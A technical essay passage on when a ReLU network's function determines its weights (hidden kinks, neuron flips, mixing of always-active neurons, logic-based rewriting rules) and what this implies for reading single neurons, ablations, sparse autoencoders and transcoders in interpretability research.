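σ(3σ(2x − 1) − 2) and σ(σ(4x − 3) + σ(2x − 1) − 1).

Both equal σ(6x − 5). At x = 0.9, for example, the first gives σ(2.4 − 2) = 0.4 and the second gives σ(0.6 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4. If the first network is the teacher and the second is the student, the student has one surplus neuron in its first layer, σ(4x − 3), with its kink at 0.75. The teacher's first-layer neuron has its kink at 0.5, and the function bends only at 5/6. The surplus neuron is active, since deleting it changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0, but it is neither a copy nor an opposite of the teacher's first-layer neuron.

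This makes both versions of the claim false with a single surplus neuron. All the weights between neurons are positive. In a one-hidden-layer network with one input, that condition would guarantee even the strict version.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes a systematic form of this effect in networks with two hidden layers and an output layer. The second layer hides the kink of first-layer neuron j if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on neuron j, no positive weight on any other first-layer neuron, and no positive bias. A second-layer neuron can then be active only where neuron j is active, so nothing near neuron j's kink reaches the output.

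For example, consider

σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1).

The outer neuron is off unless σ(x₁) exceeds 1, so the function does not bend at x₁ = 0. We can move the hidden kink by adding t to the first neuron's bias and subtracting t from the outer neuron's bias, for any t from −1 upwards:

σ(σ(x₁ + t) − σ(x₂) − 1 − t).

The kink can lie anywhere from x₁ = 1 down to minus infinity. In this example it can also turn. Since σ(x₂) = x₂ + σ(−x₂), flipping the second neuron leaves a term −x₂, and the first neuron can absorb it because it is linear wherever the outer neuron is active:

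σ(σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₂) − 1).

All these versions output 1 at (3, 1), 2 at (3, −2) and 0 at (0, −2). The last has its hidden kink along x₁ = x₂, a direction in which the original has no first-layer kink. Each hidden layer is as wide as it was in the original.

The hidden kink can in general be turned only if the second layer has a single neuron. If the layer has several, each produces a visible crease parallel to the hidden kink in the region where only neuron j is active. Two parallel creases fix the kink's direction, so only its position remains free.

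### Networks with a narrow first layer

Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the solutions for networks with two hidden layers when the first layer has at least two neurons but no more than there are inputs. The first layer of such a "bottleneck" network can generally output every combination of non-negative numbers, so the second layer acts like a one-hidden-layer network whose inputs can be any non-negative numbers.

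The description covers generic weights, which exclude a negligible set of accidental alignments. If no neuron is permanently off and no kink is hidden, the function determines the first layer up to reordering and rescaling. In the second layer, each neuron with a visible kink keeps its crease and its strength but may face either way. The always-active neurons must supply the linear functions that flips leave missing. Whether they can do so depends on how many there are. Let r be their number, n₁ the width of the first layer and m the number of outputs. If the network has no neurons to spare, the possibilities include:

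| Always-active neurons | Allowed orientations of the other neurons | Free numbers for each orientation |
|---|---|---|
| r smaller than both n₁ and m | only the original one | r² |
| r = n₁, with n₁ ≤ m | all | r² |
| r = m, with m < n₁ | those that meet a half-space condition | r² |
| r = m + 1, with m + 1 ≤ n₁ | all | m² + m + n₁ |

With one output, the half-space condition means that the required linear function must have weights of the same sign on all the first-layer neurons, so one always-active neuron can supply it. Two always-active neurons with outgoing weights of opposite sign can supply any linear function, so they replace the linear pair.

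A network of this kind can be checked for uniqueness from signs alone. A generic bottleneck network is non-identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- The second layer hides a first-layer kink.

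If the weights and biases are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, these conditions give the chance that a network is identifiable. With n₂ neurons in the second layer, it is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁ × 2^(−n₂(n₁ + 1)).

This figure is 53% for two neurons in each layer and 99% for ten in each. It falls to 38% with ten neurons in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, because a wide second layer is more likely to contain a neuron whose signs all agree.

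The explicit description also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic bottleneck networks compute the same function. If neither network has a hidden kink or a permanently inactive neuron, the test can match the first layers up to order and scale. It can then compare the second layers' creases, the change of slope at each crease, and the linear function on one region. Wider first layers are harder to test because their outputs fill only part of the non-negative region, and the number of activation patterns to check may grow exponentially.

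With three hidden layers, checking consecutive pairs is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that each pair of consecutive layers can be identifiable while the composition of all three is not. The cause is easy to see in an example. Let the second and third layers be

z₁ = σ(2y₁ + y₂ − 1), z₂ = σ(−y₁ − 2y₂ + 2), and σ(z₁ − z₂ + 3).

Because y comes from a ReLU layer, y₁ and y₂ are never negative, so z₂ never exceeds 2 and the last neuron's input sum is always at least 1. The neuron is therefore always active, and its bias is free. If y₁ and y₂ could be negative, the neuron would sometimes be off, as at y = (−5, 0), where its input sum would be 0 − 7 + 3 = −4. Each pair of layers, followed by an output layer, passes the sign test on its own. The always-active neuron, whose weights have mixed signs, appears only when all three layers are considered together.

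### When the function determines the weights

Despite these freedoms, some deep networks are identifiable. The known results have become stronger mainly by allowing more combinations of layer widths.

| Result | Widths it covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert (2020) | at least two, never increasing from one layer to the next | an open set of networks identifiable among generic ones |
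| Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) | every hidden layer at least as wide as the input, which has at least two coordinates | an open set identifiable within a suitable class |
| Grillo and Montúfar (2026) | input and every hidden layer at least two | an open set identifiable among all networks of the same shape |

An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so any small enough change to the weights preserves the property.

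In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert leave open whether a network with exceptional weights might compute the same function as one of their identifiable networks. Ramakrishnan used a flipped three-neuron network to challenge a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, by Grigsby and colleagues. That network is one reason Grigsby and colleagues' result needs a restricted comparison class. They also estimated numerically how often randomly initialised networks have hidden symmetries, which are freedoms beyond reordering and rescaling. The chance of having none appeared to fall towards 0 as depth increased, and to rise towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs increased.

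*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removes both the condition on the ordering of the widths and the restriction to a special class. The proof uses bends in the neurons' creases as a clue to the order of the layers. A later neuron's crease generally bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's crease, because the slope of the later neuron's input sum changes there. In σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1), for example, the outer neuron's crease runs along x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative and along x₁ = 1 + x₂ where x₂ is positive. It bends where it meets the first-layer crease x₂ = 0, which stays straight.

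Grillo and Montúfar build networks in which this clue is always available within a bounded region. The creases of each layer are nearly parallel there and do not meet, while every crease of the next layer crosses all of them. At every input in the region, at least one neuron in each layer is active, so no kink is hidden. A reconstruction method by Rolnick and Kording (2020) then recovers the network layer by layer, except for which side of its crease each neuron in the last hidden layer is active on. Flipping any set of these neurons would leave behind linear functions that cannot cancel for generic weights, so the active sides are also determined. Finally, a dimension count excludes functions that some network with exceptional weights could also compute.

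The clue can fail for exceptional weights. The function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) bends along three rays that meet at (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that compute it, and a different ray comes from the first layer in each, so the function alone does not determine which ray belongs to the earlier layer.

Their result also shows that the largest number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The subtraction accounts for rescaling. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 15 parameters and four hidden neurons, so this number is 11. If a hidden layer has only one neuron, all later layers depend on a single number and their creases cannot cross the earlier ones. It is an open question whether identifiable weights always exist in that case.

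### Minimal networks that are not unique

Even with one hidden layer, a ReLU network with the fewest possible neurons need not be unique, as the linear pair that computes x showed. But such networks are exceptions, and almost any small change to their weights removes this non-uniqueness.

In deeper networks the exceptions can fill an open set. Grillo and Montúfar consider networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. They start with an identifiable network and add a last hidden layer in which two neurons are always active and the others have visible kinks. The two always-active neurons can mix as before. They argue that there is nevertheless an open set of such networks that are all minimal, meaning that no network of the same depth with fewer neurons in some layer, and no more in any other,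 computes the same function.

They compare dimensions. Mixing uses up some parameters, so these networks produce a family of functions whose dimension is below the maximum. Removing a neuron lowers the dimension by the combined width of the two neighbouring layers. If this reduction is larger than the one from mixing, the smaller networks cannot produce the whole family.

The paper's count of two dimensions lost from mixing omits the biases. The output bias can also offset a shift in each always-active neuron's bias, so the loss is four, which matches the r² of Gegenfurtner and colleagues. The comparison still holds if the two layers next to every hidden layer have at least five neurons in total. At the narrowest widths, where they have only four, the two reductions are equal and the proof needs a further argument.

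Wherever the result holds, removing every surplus neuron does not make the remaining weights unique. A search for the teacher behind a wide student could therefore find the right number of neurons in every layer and still return different weights on each run.

### A complete set of rewriting rules

The results on narrow first layers describe the solutions explicitly, but only for a limited class of networks. Zhang and Bölcskei instead give a list of rules that connects equivalent networks of any depth, including networks of different widths and depths. They obtain it by translating networks into Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. The basic operations are easy to write with ReLU:

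| Operation | Value | In terms of ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| x or y | the smaller of 1 and x + y | 1 − σ(1 − x − y) |
| x and y | the larger of 0 and x + y − 1 | σ(x + y − 1) |

The basic theorem concerns networks with integer weights and biases, inputs between 0 and 1, and one output that also stays between 0 and 1. An algorithm turns each such network into a logical formula with the same value at every input. Chen Chung Chang had proved that if two formulas always have the same value, applying rules from a fixed list a finite number of times turns one into the other. Two networks therefore compute the same function exactly when these rules can turn one network's formula into the other's.

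Some of the rules are familiar. Swapping x and y in "x and y" reorders neurons. The rule that "x and not x" equals 0 removes a neuron that is always off. Others rearrange several layers at once. For example, "(x and y) and z" equals "x and (y and z)", which for neurons means

σ(σ(x + y − 1) + z − 1) = σ(x + σ(y + z − 1) − 1).

At x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.7, the inner neurons output 0.7 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and both sides equal 0.4. The left inner neuron has its kink at x + y = 1 and the right one at y + z = 1. Neither kink appears in the function, so this rule replaces one hidden kink with another.

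Another rule says that "(x and not y) or y" equals "(y and not x) or x". Both sides compute the larger of x and y, and in terms of neurons the rule becomes

σ(x − y) + y = σ(y − x) + x.

This is the identity behind flips, with z = x − y.

Zhang and Bölcskei add rules for division to handle rational weights, and rules for multiplication by numbers, which include positive rescaling, to handle real weights. A change of scale extends the result from inputs between 0 and 1 to any bounded box.

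The theorem excludes neurons that are off everywhere, neurons that are active everywhere, duplicates within a layer, and neurons with no non-zero outgoing weight. Zhang and Bölcskei exclude the always-active neurons because, they argue, an adjacent layer can absorb them. This works when every neuron in the layer is always active, as in the first example of this section, where the layer can be dropped. But if the layer also contains neurons with visible kinks, the always-active neurons may be necessary, as in the minimal networks above, because the layer after them does not directly receive the outputs of the layer before them.

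The rules guarantee a chain of rewriting steps between any two equivalent networks, but the formulas along the way need not correspond to ReLU networks. The theorem therefore fully explains why two networks can be equivalent, but unlike the bottleneck results, it does not give the shape of the set of equivalent weights.

### What an open set says about trained networks

If an open set of weights is identifiable, random initialisation from a distribution that covers all weights has some chance of landing in it, which may be close to one or extremely small. The same architecture can also have an open set of non-identifiable weights, and Grillo and Montúfar do not determine the relative sizes of the two sets. The percentages for bottleneck networks and the estimates by Grigsby and colleagues concern random weights, but training can change the signs and activation patterns on which identifiability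 depends.

A student that is wider than its teacher and matches it exactly is never identifiable, whatever the depth, so the positive results matter mainly for the teacher. They give conditions under which a deep network has well-defined "true units". If the teacher has always-active neurons that can mix, two students can both match it perfectly while containing copies of different versions of those neurons.

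The starting weights partly determine which version training reaches. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that gradient descent with very small steps preserves certain quantities while a group of neurons stays always active. For two such neurons with outgoing weight vectors v₁ and v₂, incoming weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and biases b₁ and b₂, one of these quantities is

v₁·v₂ − w₁·w₂ − b₁b₂.

Mixing the neurons generally changes this number, so training cannot move freely among the mixtures. Hidden kinks produce no similar conserved quantity.

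Some always-active neurons can be identified from a trained network's weights and biases. If a neuron beyond the first hidden layer has no negative incoming weights and a non-negative bias, it is linear in the previous layer's outputs at every input. Neurons with mixed signs can also be always active, as the three-layer example showed, but detecting them requires bounds on the earlier layers' outputs.

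## What this means for reading neurons as features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, often describe a network one neuron at a time. They find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, give the neuron a label, and delete it to see what changes. For a network with surplus neurons, this practice relies on an argument that people rarely write out:

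1. The wide network computes the same function as some smaller network.
2. That function determines the smaller network's neurons, up to order and scale.
3. The wide network's surplus neurons are only copies or inactive.
4. So each active neuron in the wide network stands for one true unit.

### Testing the premises

Teacher-student experiments are designed to satisfy the first premise, but a network trained on real data has no known teacher and may need all its neurons. If it does, the only question is whether those neurons are identifiable.

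The function determines the neurons of almost every network with one hidden layer. The exceptions are teachers whose neurons can be flipped without changing the width and teachers that contain a linear pair. In deeper networks, some open sets of weights are identifiable, but others are not because always-active neurons can mix.

The premise about surplus neurons is false for ReLU networks in general. With just two surplus neurons, a student can reverse the direction of true units and add creases where the teacher has none. The premise holds under extra conditions, for example if the student's outgoing weights are all non-negative and the teacher's weight vectors all lie in an open half-space.

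If all three premises hold, each active neuron is a copy of a true unit and has that unit's crease. But its outgoing weight can have any size and either sign, so the neuron may contribute far more or far less than the unit does, or its contribution may have the opposite sign.

People who read neurons usually also want to conclude that a neuron represents a concept, such as a hot day or a plural noun, but no identifiability theorem establishes this. A one-hidden-layer network with random weights is almost certainly identifiable, but its neurons point in random directions that nobody could name. A network can also encode an easily named property in a combination of neurons that have no clear meaning individually. Whether a neuron corresponds to a concept depends on the data and on how the rest of the network uses that neuron, and researchers have to determine this by experiment.

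### What the function determines

In a network with one hidden layer, the function the network computes determines every hyperplane where the output bends and the total bend at each. Anyone who can query the network at enough inputs can measure both.

It does not determine which side of the hyperplane a neuron is active on, how many neurons share the hyperplane, or any single neuron's outgoing weight.

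### Deleting one copy or all of them

Suppose a true unit σ(z) has outgoing weight 1. One student divides this weight into 0.5 and 0.5, and another into 3 and −2. At an input where z = 2, deleting neurons has these effects on the unit's contribution to the output:

| | One neuron, weight 1 | Copies with 0.5 and 0.5 | Copies with 3 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First neuron deleted | 0 | 1 | −4 |
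| Second neuron deleted | (none) | 1 | 6 |
| Whole group deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three networks compute the same function, but single-neuron tests show effects that differ in size and direction. In the last network, a researcher would find one neuron that strongly raises the output and another that strongly lowers it, although the function has only one modest upward bend. Deleting the whole group has the same effect in all three networks.

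In this example, the single-neuron effects add up to the group's effect because the output is a plain sum, but this no longer holds when a non-linear step follows. Suppose the network outputs "yes" whenever this contribution exceeds 0.8. Deleting either of the even copies alone leaves the output at "yes", so neither appears to matter when tested singly, even though deleting both changes the output to "no".

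Labels based on activations have a different weakness, which is that they don't reflect outgoing weights. Copies respond to the same inputs in the same proportions, so they all get the same label however the outgoing weight is divided. Yet the copy with weight −2 *lowers* the output on exactly the inputs where the true unit raises it. The two neurons of a cancelling pair would also get a label, although together they contribute nothing.

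Counting neurons is even less reliable. If two neurons out of 100 respond to hot days, they may be two distinct units or one unit split in two. In a ReLU network, the weight decay penalty can be the same for a single unit as for that unit split into a hundred copies. The number of hyperplanes with a non-zero bend does not depend on the split.

### A flip changes the label

A flip can reverse the label altogether. Consider a neuron σ(T − 30) that responds to a temperature T, where all temperatures in the data lie between −10 and 40 degrees. On this range,

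σ(T − 30) = σ(30 − T) + σ(T + 10) − 40.

The neuron on the left responds most strongly at 40 degrees, so a researcher would label it a detector of hot days. The first neuron on the right responds most strongly at −10 degrees, so it would look like a detector of cold days. The second is active over the whole range and would look like a thermometer. At 40 degrees, deleting the original neuron lowers the output by 10, but deleting the flipped neuron has no effect. The output of both networks starts to rise at 30 degrees, so a description of that bend is correct for either network.

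### Reading groups of neurons

Researchers can address these problems by reading groups of neurons instead of single neurons. They can group neurons that share a kink hyperplane, whichever side they are active on, and add up the bends in each group. Comparing several training runs then helps separate the creases that the function requires from those that arose by chance in one run. Expand-and-Cluster recovered most of its small teacher networks this way.

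The remedy has limits. A tolerance that is too loose merges near-copies that together compute something useful, and early condensation can make the same false directions recur in every run. Deeper networks add hidden kinks and always-active neurons that can mix. Runs of deeper networks are also harder to compare, because a researcher must align the earlier layers before comparing a later neuron's incoming weights.

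Single neurons still matter to someone who wants to edit or retrain a particular network, because the grouped description describes the function, not how that network is built. In the network with weights 3 and −2, for example, deleting the first neuron changes the contribution from 2 to −4.

The two students also learn differently. On an active input, a step of gradient descent changes each copy's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight a_i, and that change is multiplied by a_i again on its way to the output, so the total effect is proportional to the sum of the a_i². This sum is 0.5 for the first student, whose copies are even, and 13 for the second. If the copies have the same incoming weights, the same training example therefore moves the second student's output 26 times as far through those weights. The mechanism of a trained network can thus be worth describing even if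 many other mechanisms would compute the same function.

### What carries over to GELU and gated layers

Most current language models do not use plain ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, and the Llama models use gated layers, in which a neuron has two vectors of incoming weights and contributes

a φ(v·x)(u·x).

The factor φ(v·x) is the gate, with SiLU as φ in Llama, and u·x is a linear function that the gate multiplies.

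| Change | ReLU | GELU | Gated layer with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | free | free | free |
| Duplicating a neuron and dividing a | free | free | free |
| Multiplying incoming weights by a positive number | free, if a compensates | not allowed | free for u, not for v |
| Reversing the sign of incoming weights | leaves a linear function | leaves a linear function | free for u; for v, leaves a product of two linear functions |

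Zhao and colleagues explain that reordering works for any activation function applied separately and identically to each neuron, while positive rescaling requires a homogeneous one such as ReLU. Cancelling groups exist in all three kinds of layer, so the ablation example applies to all of them. However, the proofs that use creases apply only to ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions.

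Gated layers add another freedom, because neurons with the same gate vector v can have their linear parts recombined. With one output, 2φ(v·x)(u₁·x) + 3φ(v·x)(u₂·x) is a single neuron with the linear vector 2u₁ + 3u₂. With several outputs, an invertible matrix can mix the neurons, as it can mix always-active ReLU neurons in a deep network.

Flips work too, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z holds for SiLU. Reversing the gate leaves the product (v·x)(u·x), and another pair of neurons can supply it with the two vectors in exchanged roles:

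φ(v·x)(u·x) = φ(−v·x)(u·x) + φ(u·x)(v·x) − φ(−u·x)(v·x).

If v·x = 2 and u·x = 3, both sides are about 5.28. So two surplus neurons are enough for a gated student to match a one-neuron teacher without containing a copy of the teacher's neuron.

The signs of u and a can be reversed together, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation on a given input is arbitrary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. When the activation is large, one feature corresponds to inputs along the sum of the two incoming vectors and the other to inputs along their difference. Reversing the signs of u and a swaps the two features but leaves the pair unchanged.

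### Matching neurons between training runs

If a function and its training data determined what each neuron does, networks trained from different random seeds would contain matching neurons. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning*, using four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, a convolutional network, and trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The classifiers' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers correlated the activations of every pair of neurons in corresponding layers on the validation images. They then matched each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, allowing repeats, and separately paired all the neurons one to one.

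In the first layer, the best-matched pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six filters to represent human faces while another uses five, so the sixth has no partner of its own. A true unit with two copies in one network and one in the other would produce the same pattern. Matching by correlation also misses flips, because a ReLU neuron and its opposite are never active together and so correlate negatively.

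Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the exercise with five GPT-2 language models of the same size, trained from different seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), they found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four values. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly rotating those models' neurons, and called the neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT2-medium model (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

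These universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, some to the position in the text, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neurons. They are also active less often than other neurons and have larger weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that such neurons appear early, that more than 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints, and that deleting them raises the loss significantly.

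The low percentages show that a label for a neuron in one model usually cannot be transferred to a neuron in another, even when the models have the same architecture and were trained on the same data. They do not refute the identifiability theorems, because the five models compute similar but not identical functions, and nobody knows whether any of them has surplus neurons.

### Near-duplicates in language models

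Gurnee and colleagues also found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate one another within a model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. But when they compared weights instead of activations, they found very few literal duplicates.

The near-duplicates have several possible explanations. Weight decay may lead a network to spread a computation over several neurons, or the extra neurons may be left over from earlier in training. The neurons may respond to the same common inputs but different rare ones. Or each may compute the same feature with its own errors, which partly average out. Exact duplicates are rare, which favours the last two explanations.

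The weight-decay explanation would not work for ReLU, where splitting a neuron does not change the penalty once the weights are balanced. It can work for GELU, which does not allow rescaling. A GELU neuron with incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights of length 3 adds 1 + 9 = 10 to the sum of squared weights. Two even copies add 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, three add 6, and four add 6.25, so three copies give the smallest penalty. A ReLU neuron could reach 6 by rescaling, without any copies. Weight decay can therefore favour exact copies of a GELU neuron with large outgoing weights, but the weight comparison suggests that such copies are rare in these models.

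### Redundancy without single-neuron copies

A wide layer can be highly redundant even if no two of its neurons are copies. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) deleted random neurons from the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and tested the remaining network without retraining. On a digit task, about 50 of the layer's 512 neurons, chosen at random, were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. It took about 100 of 512 on CIFAR-10 and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100.

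A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from a random group of this size, with errors that looked like independent noise. As the group grew further, the gap between its test error and that of an ensemble of wide networks shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, just as the error of an average shrinks when independent measurements are added. The researchers call such groups "clones". Clones appeared only if training used weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training data.

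If the layer consisted of many copies of a few units, a random group large enough to contain a copy of each would behave like this. So would a large enough random group from a layer in which every neuron is a different mixture of a few signals. Doimo and colleagues estimate that the activations vary along only about 2, 12 and 14 dimensions in the three tasks, which fits either account. Their experiment shows that much of the layer is dispensable, but not that individual neurons are interchangeable. Deleting any single neuron from such a layer would have almost no effect.

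### One network, many explanations

So far, the problem has been that many networks can compute the same function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) study a different ambiguity, in which the weights are known but the explanation is not unique.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then enumerated its circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate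 steps when the researchers changed the neurons' values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Wider networks had more explanations. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations.

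Copies could cause part of this growth. If any one of n copies is enough for the right answer, every non-empty selection of them gives a valid circuit, so two copies give 3 circuits and five give 31. These circuits all use the same unit, so they are hardly rival explanations, and treating the copies as a group reduces them to one. But Méloux and colleagues did not check for copies, and grouping would not remove competing algorithms, which are a more serious kind of ambiguity. The task is also very easy, with only four inputs apart from added noise, and a circuit passes if it classifies them correctly.

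In a larger example, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Having several adequate explanations may do no harm for prediction or control, but finding out which algorithm the network really uses requires stricter tests, such as tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

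### Single neurons and small groups in language models

For several years, most researchers have treated individual neurons as the wrong unit for analysing language models, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Work from 2026 has partly revived the case for analysing single neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked its neurons by estimated influence, kept the highest-ranked and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits built from learned features, the usual alternative to neurons, were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the layer's outputs, after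 the outgoing weights had mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

These results concern sets of neurons, whose members may not matter individually. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search the same model for groups of neurons that were repeatedly influential together. One group has six neurons in six different layers and makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an".

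To study it, they deleted all the other neurons in those six layers except a few that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts. They measured the change in the predicted next word by the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. On 100 prompts where the group was known to matter, the results were:

| Neurons kept from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
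| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest one | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

On its own, the strongest neuron produces most of the group's effect, yet deleting it from the full group changes almost nothing, as in the "yes" example above. The six neurons are not exact copies, since neurons in different layers receive different inputs, but single-neuron ablation fails for the same reason. It does not fail for every group, since deleting one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

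Such groups account for only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues note that their method may miss groups, so the true figure could be higher.

Newer studies add to the evidence against giving each neuron a single label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a unit that responds to several distinct concepts, though an earlier automated study had labelled it with only one. In an automated test by Shabalin and Piotrowski on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, neurons were about as interpretable as learned features at their highest activations, but noticeably less so over a broader range of activations. A label that fits a neuron's top inputs can therefore be wrong for most of the other inputs that activate it.

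### Feature splitting is a different phenomenon

The learned features that researchers use in place of neurons often come from a sparse autoencoder, a wide network with one hidden layer that is trained to reproduce a language model's activations with only a few hidden units active at a time. Each hidden unit is a feature, and together the features form a dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a feature from a smaller one is often divided into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation might be replaced by one for commas and one for full stops.

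Despite the similar name, feature splitting differs from neuron splitting in almost every respect. Copies of a ReLU neuron have the same crease, respond to the same inputs and leave the function unchanged, whereas the narrower features produced by feature splitting point in different directions, respond to different inputs and belong to a new dictionary that computes a different function. Training may even make exact copies less likely. If a sparse autoencoder can use only k features at a time, as in the common TopK design, two copies take up two places where one would do. A penalty on total activation doesn't have this effect, because it is the same for two copies at half strength as for one at full strength.

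The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend partly on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their seed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under more than one seed. TopK autoencoders varied more across seeds than those trained with a penalty on total activation.

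Later studies suggest that the instability is less damaging than this figure implies but depends heavily on the settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features matter little individually and reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds but are divided up differently in each run. This resembles the six and five filters of the 2015 study. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128, and almost none with k = 256. For the two smaller values of k, stability rose along an S-shaped curve as training continued, so some of the instability in shorter runs may come from stopping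 early.

### Transcoders as students

A transcoder is closely related to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. It is therefore a wide student whose teacher is a layer of a real language model. The exact theorems do not apply, because the teacher is gated, the student must be sparse, and the match is only approximate. But one can still ask whether the student's units are copies of the teacher's.

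Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both its incoming and its outgoing weights closely match those of one neuron. They trained pairs of transcoders of several widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed, and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Dictionary size | Features found under both seeds | Share of the dictionary | Of these, neuron features |
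|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

The layer has 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately. A transcoder with 32,000 features contained a match for 78% of the layer's neurons, and one with 256,000 contained a match for 93%. In a published transcoder of similar size, a matched neuron typically had two features, usually one for each sign and occasionally a second copy.

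So the wide students largely recover the teacher's units, and those units make up most of what the students reliably learn. But the students' many surplus features are not copies, and they are generally active. In the TopK transcoders, these features often stayed close to their random starting directions and did little to reproduce how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the neuron features alone scored about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, and the other features alone scored about 0.05.

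This is good evidence that the neurons of such a layer can be recovered from its behaviour, at least in the later layers of the models studied, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. But it doesn't show that each neuron represents a single concept. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no neuron in the layer responds only to that colour. Three polysemantic neurons are active, and the transcoder features that respond only to red each combine two to four neurons. Neurons are also worse than transcoder features at detecting pairs of adjacent words. For each of 1,500 common pairs, the researchers compared the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature activated most strongly on the right pair 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did.
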